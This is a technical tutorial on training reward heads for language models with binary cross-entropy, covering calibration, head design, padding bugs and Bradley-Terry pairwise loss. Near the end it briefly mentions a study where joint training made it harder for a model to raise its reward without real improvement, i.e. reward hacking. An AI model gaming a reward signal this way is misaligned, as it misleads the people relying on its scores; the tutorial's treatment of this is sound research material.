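# Training Scalar Reward Heads on Language Models with Binary Cross-Entropy, and Averaging the Loss over Several Labelled Positions

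## What a reward head is for, and what binary cross-entropy asks of it

A reward head is a small layer, usually linear, that turns a language model's internal state into one number. Developers attach it to a pretrained model and train it so that better texts get higher numbers. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy (BCE), the standard loss for yes-or-no labels. Because BCE is a loss for probabilities, the head's output can be interpreted as a probability, such as an 80% chance that a solution is right. This interpretation may be sound or badly wrong, depending on what the labels mean, where in the text the head is applied, and how the training code combines the losses when one text has several labels.

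Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a text, the network computes a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers. The network updates the hidden states layer by layer, using attention to move information between positions. In the left-to-right, or causal, language models that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*, each position has access only to itself and the text before it. The hidden state at the last token can therefore reflect the whole text, while one halfway through a solution reflects only the text up to that point.

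A linear head computes z = w·h + b. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, sums the products, and adds a constant b. A scoring position is a token at which developers read this output and, in training, compare it with a label.

Developers want such a number because text is easier to generate than to judge. With a reward head they can draw many samples and keep the one with the highest score, or drop everything in a dataset that scores below a threshold. They can also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the reward model's scores. Picking the highest-scoring sample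 can help a good deal on its own. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for programming agents and used it to choose among 32 attempts at each of 500 software issues. This raised the share of issues that the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash resolved from 51.6% to 62.0%.

### Three kinds of label

Take a small problem. Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 8 pencils, and shares the rest equally between 2 friends. How many does each friend get? Here are two solutions a model might write:

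- Solution A: (1) 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. (2) 36 − 8 = 28 remain. (3) 28 ÷ 2 = 14, so each friend gets 14.
- Solution B: (1) 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. (2) 36 − 8 = 26 remain. (3) 26 ÷ 2 = 13, so each friend gets 13.

A preference label records that a person or program judged solution A better than solution B. It doesn't show whether either solution is good, since both could be good or both bad. The pairwise loss for such data, also known as the Bradley-Terry loss, applies BCE to the difference between the two scores.

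An outcome label records whether the final answer is right, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. A program can easily assign it by comparing the last number with 14. The label doesn't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, so B's first step is correct but still belongs to a solution labelled 0. A model trained to predict this label is an outcome reward model (ORM).

Step labels give each step of a solution its own 0 or 1, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from these labels. Solution A gets 1 for all three steps. Solution B gets 1 for its first step and 0 for its second. Whoever writes the labelling instructions has to decide how to label the third, because 26 ÷ 2 is 13 but 26 is the wrong number to divide. For both outcome and step labels, the loss is pointwise, meaning that it compares each score with its own label.

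### From logit to loss

The head's raw output z is the logit. It can be any real number. The sigmoid function

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. Going the other way, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, anyone who puts a score through a sigmoid to get a probability is thereby interpreting the score as a log odds, and not just as some real number. Each extra unit of logit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

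For a label y of 0 or 1 and a predicted probability p = σ(z), the loss is

BCE = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed label.

Suppose the head outputs a logit of 3 for both pencil solutions, which is a probability of 0.953 that each is right. The loss is −ln 0.953 = 0.049 for Solution A, which has label 1, and −ln 0.047 = 3.049 for Solution B, which has label 0. The difference is exactly 3, the logit itself, so the extra loss for being wrong grows in step with the logit. A more cautious prediction has a smaller loss when it is wrong. In a worked example by Jurafsky and Martin, a classifier gives a probability of 0.70, and the loss is 0.36 if the label is 1 and 1.2 if it is 0.

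Training moves the logit against the slope of the loss, and the slope is very simple. The derivative of ln σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the derivative of ln(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). Substituting both gives

dBCE/dz = −y(1 − σ(z)) + (1 − y)σ(z) = σ(z) − y.

This is the prediction minus the label. For Solution A it is −0.047, a slight push upward on the logit. For Solution B it is +0.953, a push downward about twenty times as strong. In a linear head, the gradient for each weight is this error multiplied by the corresponding entry of the hidden state. The gradient on the logit from one example never exceeds 1 in size, and it shrinks as the prediction approaches the label but never quite reaches zero.

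### Why the loss is lowest at the true frequency

Now suppose ten partial solutions give the head the same hidden state, so that it must give all ten the same score, and seven of them go on to a right answer. Which score has the lowest loss? The gradients sum to 10p − 7, which is zero at p = 0.7. More generally, if a share q of such cases is positive, the expected loss at prediction p is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)],

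and its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). That is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is at p = q and nowhere else. With q = 0.7 the expected loss is 0.611 at a prediction of 0.7, against 0.693 at 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99.

Losses with this property are called proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. BCE is strictly proper, but many reasonable-looking losses are not. For example, the expected absolute difference between prediction and label for the ten partial solutions is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so a head trained with that loss would drift toward predicting 1 even though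 the label is 1 only 70% of the time.

The loss at the best p is still 0.611, but a better hidden state could lower it. If the network learned to distinguish five of the ten cases from the other five, and all of the first five were right but only two of the others were, the best achievable average loss would drop to 0.337. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard decomposition of the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that remapping the scores could remove, which is 0.154 for a head that outputs 0.9 on all ten cases. Refinement error is the part that would remain after the best remapping, which is 0.611 here.

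A head is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the solutions it scores 0.8 are correct. By the proper-scoring argument, a head with the lowest possible BCE is calibrated, but this does not guarantee that training will reach that minimum.

### What the argument needs, and how training falls short

The minimum at p = q assumes that the network can output a separate, freely chosen value for each distinguishable group of cases. A linear head on a frozen language model cannot, because it is a logistic regression on the hidden state. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan et al., 2023) gives an example where logistic regression is badly calibrated even with unlimited data. Negatives are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and positives from −1 to 3, so the true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1,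 and 1 above 1. A sigmoid of a linear function cannot match these steps, and the one with the lowest loss is badly calibrated. Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs can lower the expected loss. For example, if solutions scored 0.9 are right 70% of the time, changing 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the loss. A deep network can learn this kind of correction in a layer or two, so it should be close to calibrated once training has made all the easy reductions in loss. A linear head alone can only shift and scale its logits, which is a reason to train the layers beneath it too, at least when calibration is the goal.

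But that theorem is about the loss on new data, and optimisers minimise the loss on training data. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and 2,000 labelled solutions, some setting of the weights will almost always separate right solutions from wrong ones perfectly. The gradient σ(z) − y is still not zero then, so the weights keep growing and the scores approach 0 and 1. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) shows that scores can be too extreme even with many more examples n than weights d. When logistic regression is fitted without regularisation to data that follow a logistic model, predictions at every level above 0.5 are too high, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, which hidden states are not, but the paper's experiments on real data gave similar results.

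The effect can be large in deep networks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer image classifier whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test cross-entropy got worse. Once the network classified nearly all the training images correctly, the optimiser could lower the training loss only by raising confidence. Newer models look better calibrated. Berta and colleagues report that networks trained with a single pass over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, but that fine-tuning for several passes tends to undo this. Reward heads are fine-tuned, frequently on modest amounts of data, so the older result is probably the better guide. Shum and colleagues found an average gap between score and observed frequency of 0.481 when they trained on 500 examples, about seven times the gap with 100,000.

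The frequencies a head learns are also specific to its training data. If 80% of the training solutions that led to a given hidden state were correct, the head learns to output 0.8 for that state. If a different model then writes the solutions, or the problems get harder, the true share may be 50%. The head will still output 0.8, and the old training loss can't correct this.

### Measuring calibration, and why ranking is a different matter

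The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin it takes the gap between the average score and the share of positives, then averages the gaps in proportion to the number n_m of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |share of positives in bin m − average score in bin m|.

The Brier score is simpler and is the mean of (p − y)² over all predictions. Like BCE, it is strictly proper, but it is at most 1 for a single prediction, while BCE has no upper limit.

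Neither one measures ranking. A common measure of ranking is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. An AUC of 1 means a perfect order, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Three invented heads, each scoring the same two right and two wrong solutions, show how much a head's results can differ between measures (ECE is computed over ten equal bins).

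| Head | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | AUC | ECE | Brier | Mean BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.466 | 1.689 |
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Sharp | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.105 |

The inflated head ranks perfectly although its probabilities are nearly worthless, while the constant head is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing anything. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned measures can favour a predictor that, like the constant head, has collapsed to the average. The result also depends on the choice of bins, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. Putting all four of the sharp head's predictions into one wide bin lowers its ECE from 0.1 to 0, because the scores that are too low cancel those that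 are too high. ECE is therefore a poor training target. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) makes this argument for agents that give a probability of success at every step, since an agent can have a small ECE without recovering the probability of success given the history so far.

A low BCE does not guarantee good calibration either. The sharp head has by far the lowest BCE but a worse ECE than the constant one. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) cautions about this pattern, noting that complex models can reach a low loss through accuracy.

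Applying an increasing function to the scores preserves their order but can change every probability. Dividing all logits by the same positive number does this, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to compare the calibration of image models without changing their accuracy. The order is enough for picking the best of several samples, but a filter that keeps "everything at least 90% likely to be right" needs the probabilities. Reinforcement learning can also be sensitive to the size of the scores.

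Shum and colleagues measured both properties on the same models. Their reward model has no separate head; it compares the log-probabilities of the tokens YES and NO, which amounts to taking a sigmoid of their difference. They kept the amount of training data fixed and changed the ratio of successful to failed attempts from 2:1 to 1:8. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.778 and the success rate with best-of-32 selection fell from 62.0% to 60.2%, while ECE more than quadrupled, from 0.080 to 0.349. ECE did not rise steadily (it was lower at 1:4 than at 1:2), but the overall increase fits the proper-scoring argument. Low probabilities minimise the loss when only one training attempt in nine succeeds, but the agent under test succeeded about half the time.

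They also compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%. One had three times the other's ECE and an AUC 0.095 lower. Reinforcement learning improved smoothly with the better model as the reward, but became unstable and collapsed with the other. Best-of-N results alone would not have predicted this. The failing model was worse both at calibration and at ranking across the whole range, so the experiment doesn't show which defect caused the collapse.

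## The head itself: architecture, where it reads, and how it is trained

A linear reward head adds very few parameters to a model. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model on Molmo2-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters and accepts text, images and video. Each of its hidden states contains 2,560 numbers. Suppose the pencil problem and Solution A come to 90 tokens. The network turns them into 90 hidden states, and a linear head reads one of these, usually the last. A linear head for hidden states of this size has 2,561 parameters, one weight for each number plus the constant b. It usually replaces the vocabulary layer, which outputs a logit for every token that could come next. That layer has 2,560 weights per token, or 256 million for a vocabulary of 100,000.

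Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the linear head as the most common design, and recent work still uses it. For example, *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds one to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to score how well answers fit a culture's norms. Some libraries leave the bias b out of their heads. This makes no difference in pairwise training, because b is added to both scores and cancels when they are subtracted. With 0/1 labels, b is useful because it lets the head raise or lower all its predictions at once.

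### Two classes, three classes and vocabulary tokens

Some heads have more than one output. The example in Hugging Face's *PRM Trainer*, which documents part of the company's open-source training library TRL, uses two, one for "incorrect" (z₀) and one for "correct" (z₁). A softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Dividing top and bottom by e^(z₁) gives

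P(correct) = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₀)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₀))) = σ(z₁ − z₀).

If both outputs are linear, then z₁ − z₀ = (w₁ − w₀)·h + (b₁ − b₀), which is a linear head with one output. The probability depends only on this difference. Logits of 5 for "correct" (z₁) and 3 for "incorrect" (z₀) give a probability of 0.88, while 4 and 0 give 0.98, so ranking solutions by z₁ alone can give the wrong order.

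A two-class head trains roughly like a one-output head with double the learning rate. The gradients on z₀ and z₁ are equal and opposite, so each update moves the two sets of weights in opposite directions and changes their difference by twice as much as it changes either set.

Lambert's example of a process reward model has three classes, for correct, neutral and incorrect steps. To get a single score from them, the developer has to decide how to treat "neutral". For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The score is 0.665 if only "correct" counts, 0.910 if "neutral" also counts, and 0.881 if the developer drops "neutral" and rescales the other two probabilities.

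Developers can also keep the vocabulary layer and compare the logits of two tokens, such as "+" and "−". Lambert mentions a 2022 outcome reward model that does this, and Shum and colleagues used YES and NO. The softmax over the vocabulary divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels in P(+) / (P(+) + P(−)), so the score is again σ(z₊ − z₋). In effect, this is a linear head whose weights start as the difference between two rows of the vocabulary layer. It can use what the model already learned about those tokens, whereas a new linear head starts from random weights.

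Training such a model with the ordinary next-token loss does not give exactly BCE. When the right token is "+", the loss splits into two parts:

−ln P(+) = −ln [P(+) / (P(+) + P(−))] − ln [P(+) + P(−)].

The first part is BCE, and the second penalises probability on any other token. If the model gives 0.6 to "+", 0.2 to "−" and 0.2 to everything else, the loss is 0.288 + 0.223 = 0.511. The second part shrinks toward zero as the model learns that only these two tokens occur at that position, so the difference matters mostly early in training.

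A head can also have a hidden layer. Yang and colleagues used w₂·SiLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where SiLU(x) = x·σ(x) and the hidden layer has 1,024 units. This head averaged 64.8% accuracy over six benchmarks, against 64.0% for a linear head. With four other functions in place of SiLU, the average ranged from 60.5% to 64.0%, so a hidden layer with a poorly chosen function can do worse than a linear head. The gain from SiLU was probably small because they also trained the language model beneath the head, and its many layers can already do most of what one more could. An extra layer probably helps more on a frozen model.

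| Head on a 2,560-number hidden state | New parameters | Probability of "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one output | 2,561 | σ(z) |
| Linear, two classes | 5,122 | σ(z₁ − z₀) |
| Linear, three classes | 7,683 | depends on the treatment of "neutral" |
| Hidden layer of 1,024 units | 2,623,489 | σ(z) |
| Two existing vocabulary tokens | 0 | σ(z₊ − z₋) |

### Choosing the scoring position

In a causal model only the last position has access to the whole text, so it is the natural place to score a whole response. Yang and colleagues tested this choice too. The last token's hidden state gave 64.8%, the average of all the response's hidden states 64.6%, and various combinations of the first and last tokens 62.7% to 63.4%. The average did nearly as well even though most of the states in it come from before the end of the response. (With a linear head, averaging the hidden states gives the same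 score as averaging the logits.)

The last token may be an ordinary one, such as a full stop or the 14 at the end of Solution A, or an end-of-sequence (EOS) token that the code adds. With an EOS token, the token at the scoring position is always the same. It also marks the response as complete, which helps to distinguish a finished answer from one that was cut off at the length limit. Either choice can work, but a head trained on one may give inaccurate scores on the other.

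Scoring each step requires a position at its end. TRL's process trainer puts a separator after every step, a newline by default, and uses the hidden state there. Hugging Face warns that the separator must be the same in training and in use, but matching the characters may not be enough, because the tokens can still differ. In training, TRL tokenises the separator by itself and appends it to the step's tokens. The documentation's example for using the finished model joins the steps and newlines into one text and tokenises that. Some tokenisers have a single token for a full stop followed by a newline, so the scoring position can hold a token that never appeared there in training. Code that finds scoring positions by looking for newlines will also find one in the middle of any step that contains a newline.

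A special token that never occurs in ordinary text avoids both problems. Yang and colleagues added one to separate several responses to the same prompt, so that a single run of the network could score them all. They read the scores from the last token before each separator. With four responses, this was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring each separately. Because the hidden state at the end of a response also depends on the responses before it, a score no longer measures that response alone. Later responses can't affect it, so they shuffled the order in training to keep the model from favouring a position. Joint scoring raised average accuracy from 54.0% to 64.8% on Molmo2-4B, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% on a Qwen3 model.

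### Masks and padding

Most tokens have no label, and the training code has to leave them out of the loss. It conventionally marks them with −100, a value that PyTorch's cross-entropy function skips by default. In Hugging Face's test of the process trainer, a prompt and two short steps come to 15 tokens, including a two-token double newline after each step. Each step's label goes on the second newline, so the tenth token is labelled 1 and the fifteenth 0. The other thirteen are marked −100.

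PyTorch's BCE function does not skip positions labelled −100, so Lambert's code removes them before it computes the loss. Without this step, the formula still returns a number, but the gradient σ(z) − y becomes σ(z) + 100 at every unlabelled position. This is more than a hundred times what any real label can produce, and it always pushes the logit down. The loss soon falls below zero, which can't happen with real labels. If a batch contains no labels, for example because truncation cut them off, the average is undefined, so Lambert's code returns a loss of zero.

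Padding causes errors that are harder to see. Texts in a batch must have the same length, so the code pads the shorter ones on the right or left and then has to find the last real token. An old rule in Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, was to count the non-padding tokens and subtract one, since positions start at 0. For a text of four tokens plus two padding tokens, the rule gives position 3, which is correct if the padding is on the right. If the padding is on the left, the real tokens are at positions 2 to 5, so position 3 is only the second of them, and the head scores the text from its first two tokens.

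The code does not crash when this happens. Rocketknight1's *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* changed the rule throughout the library, which now uses the rightmost non-padding token. In June 2026, Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* corrected the last model that still used the old rule, which had been returning "silently wrong logits and loss". Lambert's teaching code also counts tokens, so it is correct only with padding on the right.

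When a tokeniser has no padding token, TRL pads with the EOS token instead. The new rule, which looks for the rightmost token that is not padding, then skips the real EOS token too and finds the one before it. A user made this point in the forum thread *When training Llama for sequence classification*, and asked whether the text should end with an EOS token at all. This is harmless if training and use share the same code. But code that relies on the attention mask, a separate list of which tokens are real, will find the real EOS token, so two programs can score the same text at different positions.

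These problems have affected published models. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user's report that one model's accuracy on a reward-model benchmark was 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The benchmark's maintainers found that, for one popular model, truncation had removed the EOS token at which the head should have produced its score. Another model, given five identical copies of a text, returned five different scores between −1.98 and −2.74. After the maintainers turned truncation off and moved the padding to the left, the accuracy of the model in the user's report varied between 46.5% and 47.9%, compared with between 43.1% and 47.7% in their own tests before the change. They attribute much of the remaining variation to rounding. You can catch most padding errors by scoring a text alone and then in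 a batch with a longer one, once with padding on the left and once on the right, and checking that the scores agree apart from rounding.

### Training the head and the layers beneath it

TRL's RewardTrainer takes chosen and rejected responses and applies the pairwise loss, although Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* describes it as a tool for outcome-supervised reward models. For 0/1 labels, TRL has the process trainer, which Hugging Face classes as experimental. That trainer has an option to train on only the last step, which leaves one label per solution.

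RewardTrainer now sets the number of outputs to 1 automatically. Classification models in Transformers have two outputs by default, and the example in the April 2025 version of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* left this unchanged. This puzzled at least one user, who asked about it in the forum thread *Training RewardTrainer*. With two outputs, the pairwise loss trains two separate scores and gives no reason to prefer either. Interconnects reports that many public reward models had more than one output, in some cases on purpose.

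Developers can train only the head, the whole network, or the head and a set of adapters. Training only the head takes less compute because the hidden states never change, so the code can compute them once and store them. Yuan and colleagues trained every parameter. Yang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At the rank of 64 they used, the thin matrices for a 2,560 by 2,560 weight matrix contain 327,680 numbers in total, 5% of the original's 6.6 million.

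With LoRA, the head still needs full training. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) did this for models of 70 to 410 million parameters in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, and Hugging Face tells users to list the head, named "score", among the modules to train and save. If they forget, the head can keep its random starting weights. The loss may still fall, because the adapters can learn to move the hidden states along whatever direction the random weights define. But the saved adapter file will not contain the head, and loading it onto the original language model creates a new random one, which makes the scores meaningless. Haque and colleagues met a related fault in reinforcement learning, where some pipelines froze the adapters without warning, so the code computed a loss but the model never changed. Comparing the weights before and after one update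 reveals the problem.

A new head should start with small weights. If the entries of the hidden state are around 1 in size, random weights with a standard deviation of s give logits with a standard deviation of about s·√2,560, or 51s. For s = 0.01 that is 0.5, so the first predictions are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. For s = 0.1 it is 5, so many first predictions are above 0.99 or below 0.01, and the wrong ones have a loss of around 5. Yang and colleagues drew their weights from N(0, 0.01), a narrow normal distribution around zero, and set the constants to zero. A linear head can start with all its weights at zero, because its gradient (σ(z) − y)·h is not zero. A head with a hidden layer can't, because the first layer's weights get a gradient only if the second layer's weights are not zero, and the second layer's weights get one only if the first layer's output is not zero. When the labels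 are unbalanced, a better starting value for the constant b lowers the initial loss. If 80% of labels are positive, starting at b = ln 4 = 1.39 gives a first prediction of 0.8 and an average loss of 0.50, instead of 0.69.

Learning rates in current practice vary by a factor of a hundred. The table includes TRL's defaults and the settings from a Hugging Face example script. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

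| Setup | What is trained | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardTrainer, default | all weights | 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| RewardTrainer, advice for adapters | adapters and head | about 10⁻³ | not specified |
| Process trainer, default | all weights | 10⁻⁵ | 3 |
| Process trainer, example script | all weights | 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| The same script with LoRA | adapters | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Reward model on Molmo2-4B | adapters and head | 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
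| Reward models on 70M–410M models | adapters and head | 10⁻⁵ | 2 |

Hugging Face's learning rates for adapters are about ten times those for full training. Such rates can change a new head's output too much in early updates. AdamW, TRL's default optimiser, changes each weight by about the learning rate in its first update, whatever the size of the gradient. With 2,560 weights and hidden-state entries around 1, that update can move the logit by up to 2.6 at a rate of 10⁻³, compared with 0.026 at 10⁻⁵. Raising the rate gradually at the start would reduce these early changes, but TRL doesn't do so by default.

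The 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8, so two answers with logits of 5.00 and 5.01 would tie. This rounding hardly affects the probabilities, but it can change which of many good answers ranks first.

Lambert reports that most developers train reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, but both TRL trainers default to three. Haque and colleagues stopped at two to reduce the risk of "brittle reward patterns". Some of the best evidence for caution about repeated passes comes from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, whose labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer is in eight of them, so one pass over the pairs is eight passes over each answer. Lambert recounts that the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled these pairs into the dataset as independent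 examples, so they instead kept all pairs from a prompt in the same batch.

The same concern applies to 0/1 labels when a dataset has many solutions to each problem, since the head can learn which problems are easy instead of which solutions are right. The test set should therefore contain only problems absent from the training data. The loss on that set is worth tracking along with the accuracy, since the two can diverge, as Guo and colleagues found.

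## Pairwise training: cross-entropy on the difference between two scores

A preference label belongs to two texts at once, while a reward head gives each text its own score. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects the two. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Since a head can output negative numbers, Lambert writes each strength as an exponential, p_i = e^(r_i), where r_i is the head's score. As with the two outputs of a two-class head, the result is a sigmoid of the difference:

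P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j).

The score difference Δ = r_chosen − r_rejected is thus a logit. The label is 1, because the chosen response won, and BCE becomes

L = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−Δ)).

If the head scores Solution A at 1.5 and Solution B at 0.5, it predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability 0.731, and the loss is 0.313 if the annotator does. Listing the rejected response first gives the same loss, because the label becomes 0, the logit becomes −Δ, and −ln(1 − σ(−Δ)) = −ln σ(Δ).

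Elo ratings in chess use the same formula with a different unit. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) equates one unit of score with about 174 Elo points. The unit depends on how noisy the judgments are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry model results when each response's quality varies randomly around its score, following a bell-like curve (a Gumbel distribution) of fixed width. If one group of annotators is more consistent than another, a head trained on the more consistent group's votes needs larger score gaps for the same pairs, although the responses are no further apart in quality.

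### Which pairs drive learning

The gradients on the two scores are equal and opposite:

dL/dr_chosen = σ(Δ) − 1 and dL/dr_rejected = 1 − σ(Δ).

Each update pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.119 when the chosen response leads by 2, below 0.01 when it leads by 5, and 0.881 when it trails by 2. Learning therefore comes mostly from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Late in training these will include many pairs with mistaken labels, because a good model ranks such pairs in the opposite order to their labels, which produces large updates.

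The size of the update also depends on how different the two hidden states are. For a linear head, the gradient on the weights is

−(1 − σ(Δ)) · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

*When Distance Distracts* (2025) calls the two factors prediction error and representation distance. If the head scores two pairs as ties, but the hidden states are 10 units apart in the first pair and 1 unit apart in the second, the first pair produces a weight update ten times as large. Since Δ is the dot product of the weights and the difference in hidden states, one plain gradient step changes the first pair's Δ a hundred times as much. The paper contrasts a safety pair, whose responses differ in meaning and style, with a pair in which a right answer and a wrong one have similar hidden states. Our two pencil solutions are like the second pair because they differ only in a few digits. Training the layers beneath the head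 can move such hidden states apart, but the small distance slows this down too.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

Suppose a head scores two responses to one prompt at 3 and 1, and two responses to another prompt at −2 and −4. Both gaps are 2, so both pairs cost 0.127. A sigmoid applied to the winners' own scores gives 0.95 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The loss can't favour one set of scores over the other, because for any function c(x) of the prompt x,

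[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Each prompt can have its own offset, which preference data cannot determine. The data can constrain the spread of the scores, because doubling the gap from 2 to 4 changes the predicted preference from 0.88 to 0.98. Therefore, only differences between responses to the same prompt can be calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also concludes that a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning of its own.

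The offsets may not be random, because all prompts share one set of weights. If the head learns to give sound arithmetic higher scores on some prompts, it will probably do the same on others. But anything the chosen and rejected hidden states have in common, such as signs that the problem is hard, cancels in h_chosen − h_rejected and gets no direct training signal. Absolute scores may correlate with quality across prompts, but the loss does not enforce this correlation.

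Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires only the differences between their scores. In reinforcement learning, a per-prompt offset can add noise to the updates, but it doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the model can't choose its prompts. The widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the offset by sampling several responses per prompt and subtracting their average reward. The offsets do affect a filter that keeps every response scoring above 2 across a whole dataset. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* points to this difficulty of setting a trusted acceptance threshold.

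Developers often centre the scores. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a constant so that answers written by its labellers had an average score of 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests subtracting a running mean. Either method keeps the scores in a convenient range, but because it shifts them all by the same amount, it doesn't change the differences between prompts' offsets.

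Centring each prompt's scores separately removes those differences but introduces a new distortion. If a right solution always scores 2 more than a wrong one, centring puts right solutions at 0.2 and wrong ones at −1.8 on an easy problem where 90% of solutions are right. On a hard problem where 10% are right, it puts them at 1.8 and −0.2. The sigmoid of a right solution's score is then 0.55 on the easy problem and 0.86 on the hard one. This is the chance of beating a response with the average score for that prompt, not the chance of being right.

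The head needs absolute labels to learn an absolute scale. Treating each pair as two separate examples labelled 1 and 0 would set the offset, but it would also label a response 0 just because the other response was better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, keep the pairwise loss and add a second linear head on the same hidden state, trained with squared error to predict human ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. The ratings fix the second head's scale, although its outputs are predicted ratings and not probabilities. The pairwise head's offset remains free, but the head still benefits from joint training, which made it harder for a model to raise its reward without a real improvement in their experiments with new kinds of prompts.

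### Overconfidence, and labels softer than 0 or 1

Many preference datasets have one hard label per pair, so the runaway confidence described earlier for 0/1 labels also occurs in the gaps between scores. Once the head ranks every training pair correctly, widening all the gaps by the same factor always lowers the loss, even if a second annotator would have disagreed with many of the labels. Widening a pair's gap from 2 to 4, for example, cuts its loss from 0.127 to 0.018.

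InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how large the score gaps should become. If we assume for simplicity that all pairs are equally contested and that each labeller picks the more popular response with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.726 when p is about 0.836, so the ideal gap is ln(0.836 / 0.164) = 1.63. At this gap, the expected loss on a new vote is 0.45. A model that ranks every pair correctly but with a gap of 6 has an expected loss of 0.99, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that scores every pair as a tie.

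The most direct remedy is to ask several annotators and train on the share q who prefer the first response:

L = −[q ln σ(Δ) + (1 − q) ln σ(−Δ)].

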